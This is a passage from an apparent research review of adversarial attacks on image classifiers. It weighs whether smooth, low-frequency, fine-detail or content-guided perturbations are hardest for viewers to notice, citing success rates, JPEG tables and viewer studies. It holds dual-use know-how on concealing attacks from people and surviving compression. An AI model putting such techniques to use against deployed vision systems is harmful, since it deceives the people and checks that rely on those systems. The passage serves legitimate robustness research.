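A blur of width 2 doesn't produce anything like a shadow either. It halves the strength of waves about 11 pixels long, so much of the mottling on that scale survives. Broad shading takes a much wider blur. On ImageNet, against the more resistant of two networks, SmoothFool still succeeded on every picture up to a width of 19.3 pixels, which halves the strength of waves about 100 pixels long, or roughly two across the picture. At a width of 165.3 pixels it still succeeded on 20 per cent. The perturbations made with these wider blurs are the ones that could pass for lighting, but they are larger than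 those in the table because the size of the perturbation rises with the width of the blur. The factor of 1.8 therefore does not apply to them.

Attackers who cannot see the target model also use larger perturbations. For their transfer tests, Dabouei and colleagues scaled each perturbation so that its largest change was 16 steps. Perturbations built on one network (VGG16) fooled another (ResNet-101) on 12.6 per cent of pictures without blurring and 20.7 per cent with a blur of width 10. People may notice the pattern at 16 steps.

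### Does smoothness buy more than it costs?

Dabouei and colleagues use example images to support their claim that larger smooth perturbations are less perceptible. They report no test with viewers, and their roughness measurements cannot replace one, because a low score means only that a perturbation is smooth.

Smoothing helps with concealment only if it increases the L2 size that viewers tolerate by a larger factor than the size the attack needs. For example, if a smooth pattern has to be twice as large as grain to fool the model, but people tolerate only one and a half times as much of it, the attacker is worse off, even though people notice the smooth pattern less than grain of the same size. SmoothFool's results on ImageNet show how the size the attack needs grows with the width of the blur, but not what size viewers tolerate.

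### When the smooth change is a tint

With a wide enough blur, the perturbation becomes nearly uniform across the picture. On CIFAR-10, SmoothFool fooled the more resistant network on half the pictures at a blur width of 32.8 pixels, slightly more than the width of the picture. Dabouei and colleagues take this to mean that adding a well-chosen constant to each colour channel is enough to fool the classifier on half the pictures. At that width the perturbation probably still varies gently across the picture, but at a width of 200 their examples look like uniform colour shifts.

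Some labels were much more vulnerable to such changes than others. At a width of 100, the attack succeeded on 52 per cent of bird images and 6.5 per cent of car images against one network, and on 53 per cent of dog images and 2 per cent of car images against the other.

Whether a tint is a small change is debatable. By the usual measures, largest change and L2 size, a tint of 8 steps over the whole picture is the same size as grain that moves every value by 8 steps up or down. The tint also has zero roughness, so it is the better perturbation by SmoothFool's criterion. But grain mostly cancels out over any patch of the picture, whereas the tint moves the average colour of every patch by the full 8 steps. With the original alongside, a viewer might well see the difference at once. Without it, the viewer has to judge whether the colours are wrong, and cameras differ enough in colour balance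 that a mild tint is unremarkable.

That defence has limits when the object has a familiar colour. Dabouei and colleagues criticise an earlier attack by Hosseini and Poovendran, which shifts hue and saturation at random, for producing blue apples and red lemons. They argue that such pictures are no longer adversarial examples, because the change has destroyed evidence of what the object is. They expect SmoothFool to avoid this by keeping its perturbations small. So a tint can count as a small change as long as the lemon still looks believably yellow, but neither the roughness measure nor a limit on pixel values identifies the point at which it no longer does.

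### Patterns without edges

Heng and colleagues build smoothness into the perturbation from the start. They use harmonic functions, which satisfy

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

at every point. The left-hand side is the Laplacian, a standard way of detecting edges, so a Laplacian edge detector finds nothing in a harmonic pattern. One example is x² − y², which curves upwards from left to right and downwards by the same amount from top to bottom. Another is sin(x)cosh(y), which makes soft stripes.

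The attacker starts with a formula of this kind, scales its values to lie between −1 and 1, multiplies them by the budget ε and adds the result to the picture. The attacker then uses the model's gradients to adjust the formula's coefficients and the pattern's position, rotation and scale until the label changes. One version adds the same grey pattern to all three colour channels, and the other uses a separate pattern for each. The attack may also stretch a pattern by different amounts horizontally and vertically, after which it may no longer satisfy the equation. Stretching x² − y² into 4x² − y², for instance, gives a Laplacian of 6 instead of 0. The perturbations are therefore always smooth, but some are not harmonic.

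Heng and colleagues asked 14 viewers aged 19 to 25 to choose the better-looking picture in pairs made from the same original. Their attack had altered one picture and another attack had altered the other, with perturbations of similar L2 size relative to the picture. Each comparison between attacks used 100 pairs, and a majority vote decided each pair. FGSM is the single-step gradient attack from the first section, and BIM is its repeated version.

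| Share of pairs won by | Against FGSM | Against BIM | Against DeepFool | Against Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey harmonic pattern | 96% | 99% | 54% | 50% |
| Coloured harmonic pattern | 97% | 98% | 37% | 29% |

The wins over FGSM and BIM are good evidence that smooth patterns can look better than some kinds of grain at equal size. Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that works, the grey pattern only tied and the coloured one lost. The perturbations in those pairs were probably very small, since these two attacks produced only a narrow range of small sizes. If so, the ties may mean that viewers saw little difference, but the losses suggest that a smooth colour change can be objectionable even at sizes where grain is hard to see. Also, viewers were judging quality, and a picture can look worse than another without looking altered.

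Heng and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal image quality, which is closer to what an attacker needs to know. They measured quality with structural similarity, a standard software score, instead of using viewers. Among the pictures with the highest scores, harmonic perturbations fooled three other networks 38 to 43 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the other attacks. In the lowest band of scores they examined, BIM did better than either harmonic version. The harmonic attack did better throughout on a second score, which they devised themselves, but that score compares the pictures after a Laplacian edge detector has processed them. The detector barely responds to a strictly harmonic pattern, however large, so using the score largely means assuming that harmonic perturbations are hard to notice, which is what needs to be tested.

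They also show failures at budgets of 24 steps for grey patterns and 16 for coloured ones. Some pictures of sky and sea looked unnatural because the flat background made the pattern stand out. They advise attackers to use a small budget on such pictures, avoid regular stripes and prefer grey. Zhang and colleagues reproduce one of these failures and object that harmonic functions, like a fixed set of cosine waves, do not depend on what is in the picture. The failures complicate the original argument, which relied on the sky as a place where grain stands out, because a broad stripe can stand out there too.

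### Passing for light and shadow

The harmonic attack can imitate several ordinary effects. Heng and colleagues found that patterns based on the sine function resemble shadows or streaks of light, those based on polynomials resemble uneven exposure, and separate patterns in each channel resemble colour editing. They suggest that developers could also use the attack to find natural lighting conditions in which a model fails.

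Other researchers start with the lighting effect and look for a version that fools the model. Their results suggest that the disguise comes at a price:

- *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) imitates the gradual unevenness of brightness found in medical scans. Adjusting every pixel of this field separately fooled a ResNet-50, but the field then looked like noise. Forcing it to be smooth made it realistic and took away much of the freedom that the attack relied on.
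- *ALA* (2022) alters the lightness of a picture. Without limits, the attack succeeded more often but the pictures looked "quite unnatural", mainly because parts were overexposed, underexposed or too saturated. The remedy was to restrict the range and distribution of lightness values.
- *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) casts real shadows on objects. This needs one strong light source, works poorly in dim light or with several lamps, and cannot explicitly aim for a chosen wrong label.
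- *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) applies uneven brightness without consulting any network, so the pattern does not have to be computed for a particular model.

The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) argues that many physical attacks amount to pasting a sticker on an object, which is hard to overlook, whereas shadows are everywhere. This is a sound reason to expect shadows to raise less suspicion, but not to expect them to be smooth. Shadows in strong light often have crisp outlines, and a viewer may accept a crisp shadow more readily than a soft dark patch with no visible cause. Whether a shadow looks plausible depends on where the light comes from, what could block it, and whether other objects cast shadows in the same direction. The smoothness measures above do not account for any of these factors.

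The "Shadow Attack" in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows why an attacker might want a large perturbation that looks natural. A certified classifier gives a label and a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size would change it. The attack makes a larger change than that, and moves the picture so far inside the region of a wrong label that the classifier guarantees that label. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, says the attack keeps the change unobtrusive by penalising strong colour changes, high total variation, and differences between the colour channels. The attack therefore favours soft changes in brightness over tints, which agrees with Heng and colleagues' advice to prefer grey.

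### What recent attacks measured

Recent papers use smooth perturbations for several purposes but seldom test them on people. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) adds a smoothing term because fine noise can make a perturbation specific to one model, and makes no claim there about visibility. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) protects photographs of faces by changing their low-frequency wavelet component, and describes the results as visually similar to the originals. *SRAP* (2026), another defence against face swapping, notes that a small maximum change does not guarantee invisibility, and also reports the ratio of low- to high-frequency energy in its perturbations. The ratio gives a fuller description of the perturbation but does not show whether a higher ratio is harder to see.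 *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) found low-frequency changes too noticeable for its purpose and relied on middle frequencies.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states that there is no established measure of smoothness for adversarial perturbations and proposes two. One adds up how much the perturbation changes when smoothed by increasing amounts, giving less weight to stronger smoothing. It is similar to SmoothFool's roughness measure but does not depend on choosing a single blur.

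Shaar and colleagues tested viewers on their attack, which makes mostly low-frequency changes through an image generator's autoencoder. Eight people saw one picture at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The set included 50 untouched pictures and 50 from each of four attacks. Viewers judged 91.5 per cent of the untouched pictures to be original, compared with 19.0 per cent of those from the smooth attack. For GI-FGSM and P2FA, two attacks that adjust pixels directly, the figures were 19.2 and 11.5 per cent. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model to make its changes, reached 57.0 per cent but fooled far fewer networks.

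Viewers called about four in five of the smooth pictures modified, which is evidence against the claim that smooth changes pass as natural. The result counts less against the claim that people tolerate larger changes when they are smooth, because the smooth perturbations were considerably larger than those of P2FA, the strongest competitor, yet viewers caught them slightly less often. However, the comparison is confounded because the autoencoder noticeably alters a picture even without an attack, and viewers may have reacted to that. Viewers also knew that some pictures were modified, which makes people more suspicious than in ordinary use. Shaar and colleagues treat the study as small and only indicative.

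## The case that low-frequency perturbations are more visible

Sharma and colleagues compared how well attacks worked in different frequency bands and noticed that the resulting pictures also looked different. At a budget of 16/255, they could see perturbations restricted to the lowest 128 × 128 or fewer DCT coefficients of a 299-pixel picture. Pictures with unrestricted perturbations looked clean to them at the same budget, and even at 32/255. The visible changes did not affect what the pictures seemed to show.

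This observation rests on their own inspection of a few example images. They report no test with viewers and no viewing distance. Distance matters because the finest patterns are the first to disappear when an image is seen from far away or printed small. Someone who enlarged the examples on a screen might see more of the grain. Overall size is unlikely to explain the difference, since masking a perturbation can only lower its L2 size.

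Sharma and colleagues concluded that the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of visibility. A single visible perturbation at 16/255 refutes the assumption that everything within that budget is invisible. A safe budget would have to be low enough that even the most visible pattern it allows goes unnoticed, not just grain. Sharma and colleagues also suggested that a model could resist invisible perturbations by relying on low frequencies, without training on adversarial examples, but this works only if low-frequency attacks are visible.

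Heng and colleagues' viewers nearly always preferred harmonic patterns to the grain of FGSM and BIM, which seems to contradict this. But papers use "low-frequency" for patterns of different scales. Many harmonic patterns change slowly across the whole picture, whereas the 128 × 128 mask allows waves less than 5 pixels long, and even the narrowest mask Sharma and colleagues tried, 32 × 32, allows waves about 19 pixels long. Both results could be right if mottling on a scale of 5 to 20 pixels is easier to see than either broad shading or fine grain.

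### What JPEG throws away

The design of JPEG compression supports the view that fine changes are harder to see. An encoder cuts the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, applies the DCT to each block, divides each coefficient by a number fixed for its frequency, and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by the same number, which leaves an error of up to half the divisor. Large divisors save space but allow large errors, so it makes sense to use them for frequencies where viewers miss errors.

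CCITT (1992), the telecommunications committee that issued the JPEG standard, published two example tables of divisors, which it based on measurements of what viewers can just see. Ahumada, Watson and Peterson, working at NASA and IBM in 1993, calculated similar tables from a model of human vision. They chose each divisor so that its rounding error would be just at the threshold of visibility. Here are the divisors for brightness waves that run straight across a block:

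| Wave number | Length of one cycle, in pixels | CCITT's divisor | Largest rounding error, in steps of 1/255 | Ahumada and colleagues' divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (block average) | – | 16 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 11 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 16 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 40 | 3.5 | 19 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 51 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 61 | 5.4 | 32 |

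The fourth column, calculated from CCITT's divisors, gives the approximate height of the wave that a rounding error can add or remove. JPEG can change the finest stripes by more than 5 steps but the slowest by only about 1. For the finest pattern in both directions at once, the divisor is 99 and the error can reach 12 steps. These errors can be visible. According to CCITT, the divisors have to be halved before the decompressed picture is usually nearly indistinguishable from the original. Halving them all leaves their ratios unchanged, so an attacker who wants to hide a change should still put it in the fine waves.

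The colour table is steeper: its first row begins 17, 18, 24 and 47, and the rest of the row is 99. In Ahumada and colleagues' model, sensitivity to colour starts to fall at a quarter of the frequency where sensitivity to brightness does. Fine coloured grain should therefore be easier to hide than a gradual change of colour, which fits Heng and colleagues' results, where coloured patterns compared poorly with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

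The size of the advantage depends on how people view the picture. CCITT offered its tables only as examples, and Ahumada and colleagues note that the tables suit one particular viewing situation. Their own model, with pixels 0.028 degrees apart, gives the finest wave (about 15.6 cycles per degree) a divisor about three times as large as the slowest wave's, compared with five and a half times in CCITT's table.

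The tables are also a weak guide to broad shading. The slowest wave a block can represent is 16 pixels long, and anything slower appears mainly as a difference between block averages. SmoothFool's wider blurs favoured waves of about 100 pixels or longer. Ahumada and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to brightness peaks at middle frequencies. They modelled it as flat at the low end so that no new errors would appear when a viewer moved further away, which raises the frequency of every pattern in cycles per degree. The small divisors for slow waves therefore partly reflect this design choice.

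Compression also differs from an attack in where it adds error. In a perfectly flat block, every coefficient except the average is already zero, and rounding leaves it at zero. JPEG therefore makes its large errors where the picture already has fine detail. It never adds fine stripes to a blank wall or a clear sky, whereas an attacker might add 5 steps of them. The divisors show how much error a designer will accept in each wave, but they don't depend on what is in the picture, as Ahumada and colleagues say of their own.

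### Two attacks on fine detail

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, built an attack called SSAH that is designed to leave the coarse version of the picture unchanged. It targets the network's features, the list of numbers that describes each picture internally, rather than the label. The attacker records the features of a batch of pictures, then alters a picture so that its features become less like the original's and more like those of the least similar picture in the batch. The attack puts less weight on a similarity score that is already near its goal, which avoids unnecessary changes.

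The frequency restriction uses the Haar wavelet, which splits each 2 × 2 block of pixels into an average and three differences. Let φ(x) be the picture x with every pixel replaced by its block's average. SSAH adds a penalty proportional to

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the original's averages and those of the altered picture x′, counted at every pixel. Changes that cancel within each block cost nothing.

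The rows from the first section show how this penalty differs from SmoothFool's aim, with pairs of pixels in place of blocks. The changes in the alternating row cancel within every pair, so its penalty is 0. The changes in the half cosine wave hardly cancel, and its penalty is 41, the sum of their absolute values. SmoothFool's roughness measure gives the alternating row the higher score.

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes detail from the picture instead of adding it. Like JPEG, the attack splits the picture into 8 × 8 blocks, divides their DCT coefficients and rounds the results, but it chooses the divisors to fool the network. The divisors all start at 1. At each step the attacker uses the gradient to decide which to raise or lower, up to a limit of 20, 60 or 100 above the starting value. Rounding normally blocks the gradient, because a small change in a coefficient usually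 leaves the rounded value the same, so Duan and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve that they gradually steepened into a staircase. With ordinary rounding, the attack succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

AdvDrop fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.6 per cent of pictures at the lowest limit and on all of them at the highest. Removing fine detail indiscriminately is much less effective, so the attack has to target the particular details that the network depends on. When Duan and colleagues deleted the high frequencies, the network still classified 86.5 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 30 per cent when they deleted the low frequencies.

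AdvDrop's limit applies equally to every divisor, so the attack can round low frequencies much more coarsely than JPEG would. At a limit of 100, it could flatten a gentle gradient into visible blocks. Duan and colleagues found that the attack mostly removed high frequencies and favoured highly textured areas, such as a penguin's plumage, but the limit doesn't guarantee this.

### How good the pictures look

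Luo and colleagues compared attacks on ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the overall distribution of neural network features differs between the original and altered pictures. Lower scores are better.

| Attack | Success rate | Published size | Largest change, in steps of 1/255 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAH | 98.0% | 1.81 | 3 | 3.90 |
| SSAH without the frequency penalty | 98.6% | 2.34 | 3 | 4.63 |
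| AdvDrop | 99.8% | 14.95 | 15 | 11.28 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.3% | 1.51 | 10 | 12.14 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | almost 100% | 54.97 | 8 | 45.51 |

SSAH has the best score, but the frequency penalty accounts for little of its lead. Without the penalty, the attack already scored 4.63, far ahead of Carlini–Wagner. The penalty also made the perturbation smaller, which could explain some or all of the remaining improvement. The penalty reduced the change in the coarse picture from 1.05 to 0.06 on Luo and colleagues' measure, but that measure is nearly the same quantity as the penalty.

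Luo and colleagues label the published sizes as L2, but PGD's 54.97 may be a squared value, because a budget of 8/255 limits the L2 size of a perturbation to about 12 on a 224×224-pixel colour picture. Whether or not the figures are squared, SSAH and Carlini–Wagner both change a typical pixel value by about 1 step. Much of SSAH's invisibility may come from the small size of its perturbations.

AdvDrop better supports the case for hiding changes in fine detail. Its changes are ten times as large as Carlini–Wagner's, or about three times if the reported figures are squared, yet its FID is slightly better. This suggests that removing detail damages a picture less than adding the same amount of noise. But FID is based on a neural network's responses, and it describes a set of pictures, so it may miss an obvious flaw in one of them.

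Neither paper reports a test with viewers. Luo and colleagues rely on example pictures and scores. Duan and colleagues use example pictures and LPIPS, a score that compares two pictures using a neural network's features and is meant to agree with human judgement. AdvDrop scored better than PGD on LPIPS. Luo and colleagues also measured perceived colour difference. PerC-AL, an attack designed to minimise that difference, scored 91, against 124 for SSAH and 153 for Carlini–Wagner.

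### Recent work

Attacks on models that handle images and text can succeed using only high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, PGD restricted to high frequencies succeeded on 82 per cent of 400 samples at a budget of 8/255. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* justifies avoiding low frequencies partly on the grounds that people often fail to notice high-frequency changes.

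Defences against face swapping have taken the opposite approach to SSAH. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* leaves the high-frequency wavelet component unchanged. *SRAP* splits a perturbation into layers ordered by strength and keeps the strongest. In measurements on ten face pictures, the top 50 layers held 83 per cent of the energy, and 93 per cent of the energy in the remaining layers was high-frequency. This refinement is meant to make the perturbation invisible, but it removes mostly fine detail, which SSAH is designed to keep.

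Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) did not restrict frequency in *DASH*. They blended the outputs of ten ordinary attacks, choosing the weights to fool the model while keeping structural similarity to the original high. They criticise earlier attacks designed around perception, including SSAH, for often doing poorly on both success and invisibility against models trained on adversarial examples. On one such CIFAR-100 model, DASH averaged 99.8 per cent success with a similarity score of 94 out of 100, while DiffAttack averaged 77 per cent with a score of 91. Good similarity scores therefore do not require a frequency restriction, though structural similarity is again computed by software rather than judged by people.

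### Fragility and grain

Supporters of smooth perturbations reply that an attack is useless if ordinary processing removes it. JPEG, however, removes fine patterns because viewers tend to miss them. If stripes one pixel wide raise and lower the brightness of a flat grey block by 3 steps, all their coefficients round to zero with CCITT's divisors, and the stripes disappear. A half cosine wave of the same height has a coefficient of about 17, which rounds to 22, so the decoded wave is about a quarter stronger.

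SSAH is similarly vulnerable to resizing. Halving a picture's width and height by averaging the same 2 × 2 blocks would remove any perturbation that met SSAH's constraint exactly. Real SSAH perturbations meet the constraint only approximately, and other ways of resizing would leave more of them behind. Luo and colleagues tested the attack against reducing the number of brightness levels, but not against resizing or JPEG. They also sent 200 altered pictures, with a budget of 8/255, to three commercial services, and SSAH succeeded on 19 to 38 per cent. Some of its perturbations may therefore survive those services' processing, although the services might have misclassified some of the pictures even without the perturbations.

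Low-frequency perturbations have a better record here, both against the preprocessing defences that Sharma and colleagues tested and against JPEG.

AdvDrop is an exception among the fine-detail attacks. After heavy JPEG compression, it still fooled the network on about four-fifths of pictures, compared with about two-thirds for PGD and a quarter for Carlini–Wagner. AdvDrop works by removing detail, which further compression cannot restore. The size of the change also matters, though, because Duan and colleagues tested AdvDrop at its highest limit, while Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that works.

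The reply is therefore strong against faint added grain when someone will compress or shrink the picture before the model receives it. An attacker then has to use the frequencies that JPEG preserves, which are the ones where its designers expected errors to be most visible. But fragility does not make grain easier to see, and it does not matter when the attacker can deliver the exact file to the model.

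The objection that grain shows in flat areas is about visibility, and Luo and colleagues accept it. They criticise Carlini–Wagner for leaving noise that is easy to see on smooth backgrounds, and they report that SSAH's changes gather around edges and in texture, which help to mask them. Yet their penalty is the same for a checkerboard in a clear sky as for one in gravel, so it does not keep grain out of smooth areas. High-frequency changes can be well hidden where the picture already has fine detail, but the case for them is much weaker in blank areas.

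## The case for perturbations that follow the content of the image

Fine grain that changes pixel values by four steps disappears in a photograph of grass but can show on a painted wall. A broad, soft stripe might pass for lighting on the wall, but Heng and colleagues found that such stripes can stand out against sky and sea. Some researchers conclude that no fixed band of frequencies is reliably hard to notice, because visibility depends on what is already in that part of the picture. They therefore set the shape and strength of the perturbation separately for each part.

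The argument rests on masking, in which texture or edges hide a change made in the same place. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to digital watermarking, which embeds a faint signal in a picture so that software can later recognise it. A watermark moves the picture into the set a detector accepts, while an adversarial perturbation moves it out of the set a classifier labels correctly. In both cases a stronger signal works better, provided nobody sees it. Textured areas and contours can hide a strong watermark, but almost any change to a flat area leaves a visible flaw. Engineers therefore shape the watermark to the picture, which lets them make it stronger and harder to remove.

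*Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking* (2023) applies the same reasoning to photographs of faces. Faces are mostly smooth, and perturbations are easier to notice in smooth regions, so the attack changes only the textured parts. It finds these parts by unsharp masking, which compares the photograph with a blurred copy.

### Smoothing guided by the picture

The attack in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and colleagues, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) can change any part of the image. The perturbation must be smooth wherever the image is smooth, but it can jump at edges and vary within texture.

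The attack first links each pixel to its nearest neighbours. The link between pixels i and j has the weight

wᵢⱼ = (similarity of colour) × (closeness in position),

so it is strong between two neighbouring pixels of the same wall and very weak across the wall's edge. The attack calculates these weights once, from the original picture.

It then needs a way to smooth a raw perturbation z along the strong links. The smoothed perturbation r is the one that minimises

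(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ (r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²,

where r̂ᵢ is the perturbation at pixel i divided by √dᵢ, and dᵢ is the total weight of that pixel's links. The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 0 there is no smoothing. Zhang and colleagues used 0.997 for ImageNet.

The minimum has an exact formula,

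s(z) = (1 − α)(I − αV)⁻¹ z,

where I is the identity matrix and V contains the rescaled weights wᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ). The matrix I − αV, divided by 1 − α, is a regularised form of the graph Laplacian, which gives the method its name, Laplacian smoothing. A final rescaling, written ŝ(z), ensures that a uniform perturbation comes out unchanged.

The last step puts this smoothing inside the Carlini–Wagner attack. In its usual form, that attack looks for the r that minimises

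λ‖r‖² + ℓ(x + r),

where ℓ is positive as long as the model still prefers the correct label and λ sets how much the size of r counts. The smooth version replaces r with ŝ(z) in both places and searches over z, starting from zero. At every step it smooths z, tests the resulting picture on the model, and uses the gradient to update z. Information therefore spreads across a whole flat region at each step. A simple penalty on differences between neighbours would need many steps to do the same, each with another pass through the network.

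### A row with an edge

The table uses a row of eight pixels with an edge in the middle. Links between neighbours of equal brightness have weight 1, and the link across the edge has weight 0. The table compares image-guided smoothing (α = 0.997) with four passes of the light blur from the SmoothFool example.

| | Values, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 50, 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, 200 |
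| Raw perturbation z | 8, 0, 8, 0, 0, −8, 0, −8 |
| After the fixed blur | 5.1, 4.4, 3.1, 1.1, −1.1, −3.1, −4.4, −5.1 |
| After image-guided smoothing | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, −4.0, −4.0, −4.0, −4.0 |

The fixed blur adds a slope of about 4 steps to each side of the edge, where the original was flat. Image-guided smoothing keeps both sides flat to within about 0.01 of a step and puts the whole change at the edge, which shrinks from 150 steps to 142. A viewer without the original would have little reason to suspect an edge of 142 steps.

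If the original row had no edge, the same smoothing would reduce the same z to less than 0.2 steps at every pixel. With the edge, the attacker in effect chooses two values, one for each side, instead of eight. The attacker's freedom therefore depends on the picture. Zhang and colleagues' attack needed one of its largest ImageNet perturbations for a picture made of flat stripes, and they attribute its size to this loss of freedom.

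The edge also has to be strong. If the link across it has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0, the jump in the perturbation falls from 8 steps to just under 4. Texture weakens the smoothing only if it is irregular, so that a pixel resembles some of its neighbours much more than others. Dividing by the total weights cancels any overall weakness in the links, so the attack would smooth the perturbation as strongly in a row that alternated regularly between 50 and 200 as in a flat row.

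For any α below 1, the smoothing is also reversible, so every possible perturbation, including pure grain, corresponds to some z. But grain in a flat area would take very large values of z, and a search that starts from zero and penalises the size of the perturbation is unlikely to reach them.

### What the constraint cost

Zhang and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the NeurIPS 2017 competition and gave each attack full access to the model. PGD₂ is a version of PGD that limits the L2 size of the perturbation. The "quick" smooth version of PGD₂ smooths each gradient before using it, without building the smoothing into the objective. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

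| Attack | InceptionV3 | ResNetV2-50 | InceptionV3 trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₂ | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 | 100%, 3.89 |
| Quick smooth PGD₂ | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 | 69%, 7.86 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 | 95%, 6.43 |
| Smooth Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 | 75%, 6.22 |

On InceptionV3, the smooth attack matched Carlini–Wagner's success rate with much smaller perturbations, with an L2 size of 3.00 compared with 4.91. For a picture 299 pixels wide, these sizes are root-mean-square changes of about 1.5 and 2.4 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. The result surprised Zhang and colleagues, who expected an extra constraint to make the attack less effective, and they concluded that smoothness had no such drawback here.

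Smoothing may have helped mainly by making a poor search easier. Ordinary Carlini–Wagner could have found every perturbation that the smooth attack found, so its larger average perturbation means that its search stopped well short of the minimum, and PGD₂'s 1.80 confirms this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how Carlini–Wagner's optimiser handles the size penalty. The smooth attack's perturbations were still two-thirds larger than PGD₂'s on both ordinarily trained networks.

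The quick version differs from PGD₂ only in the smoothing, so comparing the two shows the effect of smoothing directly. Its perturbations were 17 per cent larger than PGD₂'s on InceptionV3 and 32 per cent larger on ResNetV2-50, and it failed more often. On some pictures the smoothed gradient pointed in a very different direction from the original, so the attack had to travel further to cross the boundary, as SmoothFool does when its blur changes the direction of the normal. Some of the resulting perturbations were visible. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering the perturbation is not enough, even with a filter guided by the picture, and that the smoothing has to be part of the optimisation.

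The smooth attack also did worse against the adversarially trained InceptionV3, where its success rate fell to 75 per cent. On MNIST digits, however, it did better than ordinary Carlini–Wagner against an adversarially trained network, succeeding on 99 per cent compared with 93 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested transfer to a version of InceptionV3 that first applies a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves strong edges. The smooth attack succeeded on 68 per cent of pictures and Carlini–Wagner on 82 per cent, but Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were larger. If only perturbations with an L2 size of up to 5 count, the rates are 67 per cent for the smooth attack and 50 per cent for Carlini–Wagner. Both attacks almost always failed to transfer to the adversarially trained model. The smooth attack was also slower, averaging 205 seconds per picture compared with 47 for Carlini–Wagner.

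### Was it less visible?

The journal version adds a software measure of visibility, most apparent distortion (MAD), which compares the altered picture with the original. Zhang and colleagues chose MAD because an earlier study had found that, of fifteen such measures, it agreed best with viewers' judgements. On ImageNet, 93 per cent of the smooth attack's pictures scored better than Carlini–Wagner's version of the same picture. In most of the other cases, both scores were so good that the two changes were probably about equally hard to see.

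Because the smooth perturbations were also smaller on average, this count cannot show how much of the improvement came from their shape. Two of the published examples, including the striped picture, are more informative because the smooth perturbation was larger than the one it was compared with and still scored better. Zhang and colleagues do not give a similar count against PGD₂, whose perturbations were smaller than both of the others.

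They also propose a way to look for tampering without the original. Adversarial magnification replaces each pixel value x with

(x − μ) / (βσ + (1 − β)σ_Ω),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels around it, σ_Ω is the standard deviation over the whole picture, and β is 0.8. The calculation of μ and σ gives more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour, so that a strong edge doesn't distort them. Subtracting μ removes the local brightness, and the division enlarges whatever variation remains in quiet areas.

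Suppose a picture has a σ_Ω of 60 and contains a wall whose grain varies by 1 step and grass that varies by 30. The denominator is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 60 = 12.8 on the wall and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 on the grass. Dividing by these turns the wall's grain into 0.08 and the grass's variation into 0.83. The grain goes from a thirtieth of the grass's variation to about an eleventh, so it is much easier to see.

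When Zhang and colleagues magnified adversarial images, the perturbations from several popular attacks became visible. One of these, a universal attack, adds the same pattern to every picture, and that pattern was clear enough to recognise. The smooth adversarial example still looked like the original when both were magnified.

The demonstration uses one photograph, and Zhang and colleagues judged the result themselves. Magnification is also best at revealing fine variation in areas that should be flat, which is the fault their attack is designed to avoid. Because the method subtracts the local mean, it would also remove much of a broad shadow or tint, so a very low-frequency perturbation might pass too. Magnification is therefore good evidence that grain on flat surfaces gives an attack away, but poor evidence for preferring image-guided perturbations to broad shading. As Zhang and colleagues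 acknowledge, software might still detect a perturbation that passes.

### Limits based on what viewers can just notice

Other attacks use vision research to set limits on their perturbations. A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change a viewer can detect under given conditions, and image-compression engineers have models that estimate it for each frequency or each part of a picture.

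Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, set a separate limit for each wave in an 8 × 8 block. They took the limits from an earlier version of Ahumada's model, assumed a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, and then doubled them. For waves that run straight across the block, the doubled limits convert to about 4.3 steps in pixel value at wave number 1, 1.4 at wave number 3 and 4.5 at wave number 7. The limits are tightest at middle frequencies, whereas those in the JPEG tables are also tight for the slowest waves.

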